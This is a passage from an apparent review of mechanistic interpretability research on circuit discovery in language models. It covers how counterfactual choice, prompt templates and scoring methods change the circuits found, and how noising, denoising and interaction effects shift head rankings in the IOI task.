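Muratore and Mathis learned a subspace from questions with lettered options, and it worked only partly on questions with numbered ones. The model may use different mechanisms for the two formats, or it may use a single mechanism that the lettered questions only partly revealed. The same uncertainty arises whenever a new counterfactual, set of prompts or kind of ablation produces a different circuit. In the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda's two corruptions flagged different groups of heads in the same circuit, so different results don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. *MIB* avoids the question by fixing the counterfactual for each input.

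### Overlap and transfer

Many recent studies describe a circuit as a set of edges. An edge connects a component to a later one that takes its output as input, and an experimenter can patch each edge separately, as in path patching.

The usual measure of how similar two circuits look is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

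Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 of them have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index is also low when one circuit is much larger than the other. If a 100-edge circuit lies inside a 1,000-edge circuit, the index is 0.1. Some researchers therefore also report recall, the share of one circuit's edges that the other contains, which is 1 for the smaller circuit in this example.

Transfer measures whether a circuit found under one condition still gives the right answers under another when the experimenter noises every edge outside it.

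Neither measure is enough to establish whether two circuits are the same mechanism. If a model has two separate routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own, two searches could each find a different one. The resulting circuits would share no edges but still transfer perfectly. Transfer can also fail when there is only one mechanism. A circuit that contained the IOI name movers but not the S-inhibition heads would fail on any test that corrupted the repeated name. Even identical components can work differently on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same IOI head kept its general role but carried different signals depending on the sentence's phrasing.

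### Doubts about a single circuit

By 2025, several researchers had questioned whether each task has only one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, such as "A and B", and listed every candidate explanation of each network. Many circuits reproduced a network's output without error. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

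The usual tests can't single out one circuit as the right one, a problem called non-identifiability. If it also affects language models, two experimenters using the same prompts could each report a valid circuit, and the two circuits could share few edges. Finding a new circuit with a new counterfactual would then not be evidence of a new mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the sample of prompts. They tested EAP-IG, which applies the integrated-gradients variant of attribution patching to edges. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the circuits changed significantly with new prompts from the same source and could change dramatically with paraphrased prompts.

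Some of this variation comes from the scoring method, because EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. Suppose it averages over two steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. During the first step, the gradient is 1 but the activation stays at 0. During the second, the activation rises to 4 but the gradient is 0. The activation never changes while the output is sensitive to it, yet EAP-IG gives it a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change during that step, which gives 0. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits their method found on new samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

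They also trace the most extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts to a small denominator. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so when the full model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, a small error produces a huge score. For one prompt, the score missed its ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and by around 80 with a larger one. Such an extreme score is a poor measure of how well the circuit matches the model.

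### Four ways to corrupt a protein

The most direct test of counterfactual choice used models trained on proteins, with each amino acid as a token. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) masked one amino acid in one copy and had the model fill it in, which it can do by looking up the matching position in the other copy. Their main model, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters), was right 99% of the time when the copies were identical and 79% of the time when they differed.

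To corrupt a sequence, they altered the unmasked copy so that it no longer supplied the answer. They compared the circuits from four ways of doing this:

- replacing every amino acid with its closest match, based on how readily evolution substitutes one for another
- replacing half of the amino acids with their worst matches
- shuffling the segment
- masking the whole segment.

For each corruption, Pomerants and colleagues ranked heads and MLP layers by attribution patching and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85. Replacing amino acids with their closest matches gave the smallest circuits for repeats with mutations. Measured by recall, these circuits were largely contained in the ones found with the other corruptions. The circuits also remained about as faithful when tested with a different corruption from the one used to find them. They conclude that the counterfactual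 affects the size of the circuit more than which mechanism the circuit captures.

They repeated the search with individual neurons. Shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons they had found by substituting close matches, but 73.5% of those that seemed to respond to biological properties, such as groups of chemically similar amino acids. About a quarter of the neurons behind the biological part of their explanation therefore depended on the choice of corruption.

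All four corruptions remove the same information, which is what the other copy contains. The study shows that the method of removing it matters little, but the IOI corruptions remove different information from one another, and the study doesn't test the effect of that. The circuits were also coarse, averaging 158 of the model's 1,152 heads and including most of its MLP layers, which makes high recall easier to achieve.

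### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the type of counterfactual fixed and varied the words in the prompt. In their task, the prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random ones. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands.

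They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that patches each edge in turn and removes it if patching changes the output by less than a set threshold. Running it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three prompt samples for each, produced 75 circuits. The accuracy columns below are averages over conditions and samples. The last column gives the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remains with only the edges found in all five conditions.

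| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Accuracy retained by edges found in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

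Changing the word-frequency band lowered the overlap only slightly, because two searches within the same band already found many different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches of the same band. Even so, a circuit found on one sample worked almost exactly as well on another sample from its band. With only one search per band, an experimenter would have seen large structural differences and could easily have attributed them to word frequency.

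The edges found in all five conditions were not enough to do the task in the larger models. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in all four models above 70 million parameters. The shared edges included most of the previous token and induction heads, which together form a known copying mechanism.

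The best evidence against separate mechanisms comes from removing the circuits. When the experimenters patched a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%. If another circuit had been a complete alternative route, it would have survived the patching. The circuits therefore seem to share essential parts and differ in interchangeable edges.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words transferred better to more common words (92% correct) than circuits from more common words did to rarer ones (72%). This could be because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position in the prompt at once, so this test would miss a difference if two bands used the same edge at different positions.

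A further experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues seems to show less than they claim. They took the edges found in all five conditions and added edges described as specific to one band. The other conditions gained 81% to 97% as much accuracy as that band did. But the band's own gain equals the entire gap between the edges found in all five conditions and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges probably included many that several bands share, in which case the gains would naturally transfer.

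Their control experiment is more convincing. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those six models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

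Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar results on subject-verb agreement, although they ran fewer tests on it. None of these experiments varied the type of counterfactual, so they show that different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism, but not that different contrasts always lead to the same mechanism.

### Scoring edges or whole components

Whether two circuits seem equally good also depends on which activations the experimenter leaves clean. In edge-level scoring, only the circuit's edges carry clean activations. In source-level scoring, if a component has any edge in the circuit, all its outgoing edges carry clean activations, including those the search rejected.

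Source-level scoring can make a poor circuit look almost complete. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit made of edges found in all five conditions had 12% accuracy with edge-level scoring, and source-level scoring raised this by 85 percentage points. The increase was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points. Circuits with the same heads but different edges also become identical under source-level scoring, so it can hide real differences in structure.

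The opposite problem can arise when edges are the unit of comparison. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features to change a model's behaviour. It connects features in successive layers that are active together and point in similar directions, and keeps the connections that occur more often on prompts showing the behaviour than on a contrasting set. At each layer, it then averages the directions of the remaining features and adds the result to the residual stream.

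Suppose one contrasting set leaves the connections A→C and B→D, and another leaves A→D and B→C. The overlap is zero, but both circuits contain the same four features, so the method makes exactly the same change to the model. An edge overlap near zero can therefore be compatible with identical interventions. (These connections are based on correlation and geometry rather than patching, so they are weaker evidence of causal links.)

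### Fifteen thousand analyses of the IOI task

The strongest opposing claim comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale asks whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such documentation would be of little use if two competent analysts examined the same model with the same software and reached contradictory conclusions.

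Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including the corruption, the ablation method and the evaluation metric, and took every option from published software. 15,840 combinations of these options ran successfully, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit that met the threshold for its metric. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the behaviour occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is.

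Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2% of the time, and the median overlap between their circuits was 4%. The most common claim, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28%, was that it is small and mainly in the late layers. The table shows how often two analyses still disagreed when they had one thing in common.

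| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Number of edges in the circuit | 27.5% |

Using the same corruption barely increases agreement between analyses, but they still differ in everything else, so this doesn't show that the corruption has little effect. The combination of ablation method and corruption accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, which fits the finding from the protein model that the counterfactual mainly affects circuit size.

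Differences in size also explain much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and according to Mahale's counts for each size, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. The Jaccard index for such a pair can't exceed 4%, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The median of 4% is therefore close to what the sizes alone would produce, so it is poor evidence that the circuits are unrelated.

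The contradiction between early and late layers has a similar explanation. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same claim, which was the most common one, judging by the counts. These circuits make up 87% of the analyses behind that claim, so comparing the two leading claims mostly means comparing very large circuits with small ones.

Circuits of equal size still led to different claims 27.5% of the time. This average includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed, but their agreement is weak evidence because even random circuits of that size all led to one claim. For each size up to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 34% and 58%. Random circuits disagreed more often overall, at 42.3%, so the searches were finding something, but two analysts who each reported the main layers of a small IOI circuit would often contradict each other.

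The remaining analyses were also unevenly spread across metrics. The threshold eliminated 52.3% of analyses overall, but 78% of those for sufficiency and 0.3% of those for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness made up 52% of the remaining analyses, up from a quarter. The headline rate could be higher or lower with a different mix of metrics.

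### Whether the circuits make the same mistakes

Mahale considered whether these circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as in the Pythia study, and rejected this because their errors were almost unrelated. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 1 means two circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same prompts and 0 means they agree only as often as their accuracies would predict.

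This is weaker evidence than it first appears. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of the prompts, which is roughly chance if being right means preferring the correct one of the two names. Two sets of random answers will have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism the full model uses. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for larger and more accurate circuits too, so randomness doesn't fully explain the low agreement. But the errors of these larger circuits could depend on which corrupted activations reach the answer from outside the circuit, which would vary even between two incomplete versions of the same mechanism.

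The same objection weakens one of the results on the other side. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits with 88% accuracy would agree in this way on 79% of prompts, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on 92%. So the Pythia circuits may not have made the same mistakes either. However, they did perform well on one another's prompts, and the IOI study has no comparable transfer test.

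### Different templates

Wu and colleagues found different circuits when they changed the wording of the prompts. They took 1,000 prompts for a task, written in several templates, and identified a separate circuit for each prompt. Differences in size can't explain the results, because all the circuits had the same target number of edges, chosen so that their average faithfulness was close to that of the full model. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while those from different groups shared almost no edges.

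The circuits for the IOI task and for the task of completing a later year also grouped by template, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. Random variation between searches would not produce such consistent groups. Wu and colleagues infer that the models use different circuits for different templates. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways.

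They also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights would use one circuit for all templates. As the number of nonzero weights fell, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few components for everything, so an overlap score needs a comparison with unrelated tasks before it is evidence of a common mechanism.

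A systematic test of transfer between the groups of templates is missing. Wu and colleagues report one failure, in which a circuit was chosen from one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but patching it on another prompt encouraged singular verbs. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a success with a milder change of format. They removed the ten intervening words from their copying task and compared the new circuits in Pythia-160M with the old ones. The overlap was only 0.54, but each circuit's accuracy was just three percentage points lower on the other's prompts than on its own. The original circuit got 89% right on the shorter prompts and 92% on its own, while the new circuit got 80% right on the longer prompts and 83% on its own.

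Removing filler words leaves the copying rule and the order of the important words unchanged. Different sentence templates, however, can change where the subject appears and which words separate it from the verb, so the model may need other heads to move the same information. Whether that counts as a different mechanism depends partly on how abstractly we describe it. "Find the subject's number and match the verb to it" could describe both groups of templates, even though a list of the heads involved would fit only one.

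### Making the search more stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to make a circuit less dependent on the particular prompts used to find it. They delete a random selection of the prompts, run the search on the rest, and repeat this many times. They certify a component or edge as part of the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as outside it if the search rejects it in more than that share. They leave the rest undecided.

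They prove, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the certified decisions would stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each prompt. With $\tau = 0.9$ and a 90% chance of deletion, the guarantee covers four changes. Raising the chance of deletion to 95% extends it to nine, but each search then has only a twentieth of the prompts to work with. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

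The guarantee applies to small changes in the list of prompts when the search algorithm and settings stay the same. Rewriting every prompt in a new template, or pairing every prompt with a new kind of counterfactual, would be a much larger change than the guarantee covers. A search with a consistent bias would also produce a stable circuit, so stability alone doesn't show that the circuit is right.

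Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three separate searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This removes some of the noise, but it can't distinguish one mechanism with interchangeable parts from several that each work alone. To test for that difference, an experimenter could take two circuits of equal size and accuracy, found with different counterfactuals or templates, and disable the edges that belong to only one of them. If performance drops just as much under the condition used to find the other circuit, the two probably depend on a common mechanism, whereas a drop under only one condition suggests that the model probably uses different routes.

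## How much of a component's measured effect belongs to that component?

Most circuit searches start by scoring components one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-derived these scores from causal mediation analysis and found that a noising score combines the effect that passes through the component with a second quantity that depends on the state of the rest of the model. The score therefore doesn't measure what the component does by itself. For the strongest head in the IOI circuit, the second quantity cancels almost nine tenths of the effect that passes through the head.

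### Four outputs instead of two

When the prompt changes, a component's output changes, but so does everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the component's bypass. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because components only add to the residual stream. A head's bypass is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream it reads from, which also continues past it.

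The component and its bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible outputs. Let $h$ and $r$ be the clean contributions of the component and the bypass, and $h'$ and $r'$ the corrupted ones. The logit differences in the last column are invented.

| Run | Bypass | Component | Output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(r, h)$ | 4 |
| Noising patch | Clean | Corrupted | $Y(r, h')$ | 3.5 |
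| Denoising patch | Corrupted | Clean | $Y(r', h)$ | 3 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | $Y(r', h')$ | 0 |

The denoising effect is $Y(r', h) - Y(r', h')$, or 3. The noising effect is $Y(r, h) - Y(r, h')$, or 0.5. Both compare a clean component with a corrupted one, but the bypass is corrupted in the first comparison and clean in the second. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

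$$\text{INT} = Y(r, h) - Y(r, h') - Y(r', h) + Y(r', h')$$

Here the interaction is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The noising effect therefore always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write this as NIE = PIE + INT, where NIE is the natural indirect effect and PIE is the pure indirect effect.

The same numbers show why it is hard to say how much of the effect belongs to the component. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4. Switching only the component from corrupted to clean accounts for 3, and switching only the bypass accounts for 3.5, for a total of 6.5. The surplus of 2.5 comes from the interaction between the two, and the four outputs don't determine whose share should be reduced.

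Because the denoising effect contains no interaction, it isolates the path through the component, but only while the rest of the model is processing the corrupted prompt. It doesn't measure what the component contributes on the clean prompt, when the rest of the model is in a different state.

### What makes the interaction large

The identity holds for any component and any pair of prompts, so what matters in practice is the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, let $\delta_B$ be the change in its bypass, and let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

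$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max_{z \in P} \lVert\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\rVert$$

Here $P$ is the set of streams that mix the two changes in any proportion from none to all. The Hessian $\nabla^2 \Psi$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply $\Psi$ curves, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over $P$.

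This is because noising and denoising move the component by the same amount from two starting points that lie $\delta_B$ apart. If $\Psi$ has the same slope at both points, the effects are equal. If $\Psi$ curves, its slope changes between those points, so the effects differ.

Suppose the stream is a single number and the output is its square. The corrupted stream is 1, the component's change adds 1, and the bypass's change adds 2. The four outputs are 1 (corrupted), 4 (denoising), 9 (noising) and 16 (clean), so the denoising effect is 3, the noising effect is 7, and the interaction is 4. If both changes were half as large, as they might be with a clean prompt closer to the corrupted one, the denoising effect would fall from 3 to 1.25. The interaction would fall further, from 4 to 1, because it is proportional to the product of the two changes.

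The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add up, as they do when $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the stream's entries. Attention, MLP layers and LayerNorm are nonlinear, so no transformer is affine throughout, but a transformer can be nearly affine between two similar activations. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large change doesn't guarantee a large interaction. It is more useful for explaining the interaction than for estimating its size, which can be calculated from the four runs.

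The choice of counterfactual therefore affects how reliable a single-component score is, because the pair of prompts determines both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by noising and by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement and 0.919 for IOI with swapped names, but only 0.509 for IOI with ABC corruption, which changes more of the sentence. For IOI in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, it was 0.15.

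A low rank correlation can come entirely from heads with almost no effect, but with ABC corruption the two directions also give different results for the heads that matter most.

### Heads that change rank

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. The table shows nine heads from the published circuit, with each head's rank from the most helpful (1) to the most harmful (144) in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

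| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
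| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, and eleven other heads each cause a larger drop when corrupted. L9H9 can supply the answer when little else does, but corrupting it in the clean run has little effect because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss.

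L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising, but corrupting it in the clean run improves the logit difference by 0.473. Someone using only noising would probably classify this name mover as a negative name mover.

Noising also gives low ranks to the backups. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers, and these four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising, in turn, underrates most of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. Noising puts all nine in its top 26, but denoising puts only L5H5 there, as one would expect when the corrupted sentence repeats no name.

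A count from the published ranks puts 19 of the circuit's 26 heads in the top 26 under noising and 14 under denoising. The two lists together include 23 of the circuit's heads. The three missing heads are the two negative name movers and a backup head, L11H2, all of which score so far below zero that a ranking by absolute size would include them. This supports Mueller's advice to run both directions and keep any component that shows an effect in either. Doing so also adds false positives, since the two lists together contain at least a dozen heads from outside the circuit.

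These are averages, and the effects vary a good deal between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average effect.

### Agreement is not completeness

A closer pair of prompts isn't always better, even if it makes noising and denoising agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used swapped names instead of ABC sentences, noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranked second with ABC sentences.

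Both results follow from the size of the changes. Swapping names leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so the induction heads can detect one in both runs. If the two names trade places throughout, the repeated name also stays in the same position. Wang and colleagues had found that changing the repeated name's position affects these heads far more than changing the name itself, so their output probably changes very little. A small $\delta_M$ shrinks the interaction, but it also shrinks the effect the experimenter is trying to measure, so the two rankings agree partly because both miss the same heads.

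A wide contrast such as ABC gives the induction heads a measurable effect, but almost all of it comes from their interaction with the heads that use their signal. The effect is real, but it exists only while those other heads are working normally.

### Interactions between particular heads

A head's interaction term treats the rest of the model as a single block. To find out which other heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads in pairs and measured their cross-interaction, the loss from noising both heads minus the sum of the losses from noising each separately. Two heads that can replace each other, like the inputs of an OR gate, have a positive cross-interaction because performance drops sharply only when both are noised. Two steps in a chain, like the inputs of an AND gate, have a negative cross-interaction because noising the second step does little further harm once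 the first is noised.

(The signs are the reverse of those for a single head's interaction term. Redundancy makes a head matter less when the rest of the model is clean, which gives a negative term, and matter more once its substitute is gone, which gives a positive one.)

The results for chains match the published circuit. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had a negative cross-interaction, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect. The strongest interaction, −0.503, was between L8H6 and L5H5.

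Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. Each head's cross-interaction with the name movers as a group was at most 0.02 in magnitude. Their negative interaction terms, which had suggested that they stood in for the name movers, must therefore reflect something else in the model.

Two backups that Wang and colleagues had not described as resembling name movers responded much more. When the experimenters noised the name movers, the noising effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). The eight backups could still sustain the behaviour together, as Gong and colleagues found, but these measurements suggest that a few heads contribute most of the effect.

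Removing the name movers changed the effect of the negative name mover L10H7 from −1.25 to 0.27, a larger change than in any backup. Much of the apparent compensation for a lost name mover may therefore come from a head that no longer counteracts it. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' proposed explanation of self-repair.

L10H7 also shows that the sign of a single head's interaction term reveals little. L10H7 and the induction heads both have positive terms, but cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads are positive for L10H7 and negative for the induction heads.

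Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the same analysis to the early MLP layers that GPT-2 small uses to complete a later year. An earlier study had described these layers mainly as a chain. Most pairs did have negative cross-interactions, but layer 2 overlapped with layers 1 and 3. Ablating layer 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, layer 2 alone by 0.517, and both together by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Nobody had removed combinations of these layers before, so there is no independent result to check this against.

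### Removing everything does less damage than removing the circuit

The same arithmetic applies to whole sets of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, then the 118 heads outside it, then all 144.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two sets acted independently, noising all the heads would do 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19 of damage. The measured damage is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52 (the rounded figures give −2.51). Noising the circuit alone did more damage than noising every head, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

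The effect of the heads outside the circuit evidently depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. If we expressed each set's effect as a share of the total, the circuit would account for 129% and the other heads for 39%.

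A faithfulness test therefore measures only what the outside heads contribute while the circuit is working, not what they do without it.

### Why ranking fails and exhaustive testing is impossible

A common way to build a circuit is to score each component individually and keep the highest-scoring ones. This can miss heads that can replace each other, and it can also select heads whose effects overlap. Suppose heads A and B are steps in one chain, so removing either or both lowers performance by 2. If head C has an independent effect of 1.5, A and B would rank highest, although removing A and C would lower performance by 3.5.

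*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that, among ten heads from the IOI circuit, L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 showed almost no effect when mean-ablated individually but contributed substantially in pairs. A ranking by individual effect would miss all three. Yet L4H11 has the seventh-highest score in the noising results above, which used ABC sentences instead of averages. The replacement values therefore also affect which heads a single-component search overlooks.

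More accurate scores for individual components would not solve the problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses exact patches to improve gradient-based estimates, but cautions that accurate estimates for separate components don't make a circuit faithful when those components are patched together. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) raises the same problem for edges, since a single score per edge doesn't explicitly represent whether that edge's effect depends on another edge.

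The complete answer is known in principle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their separate noising effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions, and all 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is far too many to test even at a billion subsets a second.

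### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each component a single score that takes its interactions into account. The amount a component adds when it is restored in a corrupted run can depend on which components were restored before it. Its Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of restoring the components one at a time.

A component and its bypass can be added in only two orders. The component contributes its denoising effect if it is added first and its noising effect if it is added second. Its Shapley value in this two-part game is therefore the average of the two effects, or equivalently the denoising effect plus half the interaction. For L9H9, this would be (2.575 + 0.294) / 2, or about 1.43.

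The even split comes from a fairness rule rather than from evidence about the model, and it can hide information an experimenter needs about how a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. By the same calculation, the name mover L10H0 would score 0.60 and the S-inhibition head L7H9 would score 0.59. But L10H0 has a larger effect when the rest of the model is corrupted (0.82, against 0.38 when it is clean), while L7H9 has a larger effect when the rest is clean (0.99, against 0.20 when it is corrupted).

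With many components, there are too many orders to calculate the values exactly. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore estimates them by sampling, with an algorithm that concentrates on finding the highest ones. In the image classifier Inception-v3, removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the network's accuracy. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses similar approximations to estimate the values of attention heads for grammatical distinctions.

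Noising a single component doesn't generally give its Shapley value, because it is a form of leave-one-out scoring. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Shapley values have another drawback for patching. They average over many runs in which some components have clean activations and others have corrupted ones, and these mixtures may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

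### Choosing a better replacement value

Another proposal keeps the single-component experiment but changes what replaces the component's activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation can harm the model's performance because it deletes information the model needed and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion is evidence that the component matters.

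Their method replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average across the task. They start from the component's mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent so that the ablated model's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible. Because the constant is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular prompt. They prove that no other input-independent replacement can give a smaller average loss, so any extra damage from zeros, means or random activations must come from spoofing.

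On the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the loss from zeroing, 33% of the loss from using the mean, 18% of the loss from using activations from random prompts, and 89% of the loss from patching in ABC activations. Optimal ablation and ABC patching also ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.907. Optimal ablation therefore gives results fairly close to patching with a designed counterfactual, and it works for tasks where nobody can construct suitable pairs.

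Optimal ablation doesn't remove the interaction problem, however. Li and Janson still ablate the component while everything else processes the clean prompt, so two heads that can replace each other would both score close to zero. The replacement constant can also supply any information that is true of every prompt in the task. If a head only signalled that some name repeats, one constant could supply that signal on all IOI prompts, and the head would appear not to matter.

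### Scoring sets and holding the rest still

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to account for interactions without testing every subset. The paper is a follow-up by the same first author, so it isn't an independent check on the original analysis.

One of their methods is to hold some later components at their clean values while noising the component under study, so that the later ones can't compensate. Without this step, the backup name movers scored higher than the name movers (0.74 to 0.14). When they averaged over different choices of which components to hold at clean values, the name movers scored higher (1.16 to 0.60).

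Their search algorithm, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads. It assigns each head a probability of being selected, samples sets using these probabilities, noises all the heads in each set together, and raises the probabilities of heads in sets that cause damage when noised. The sets start large, which helps reveal joint effects, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

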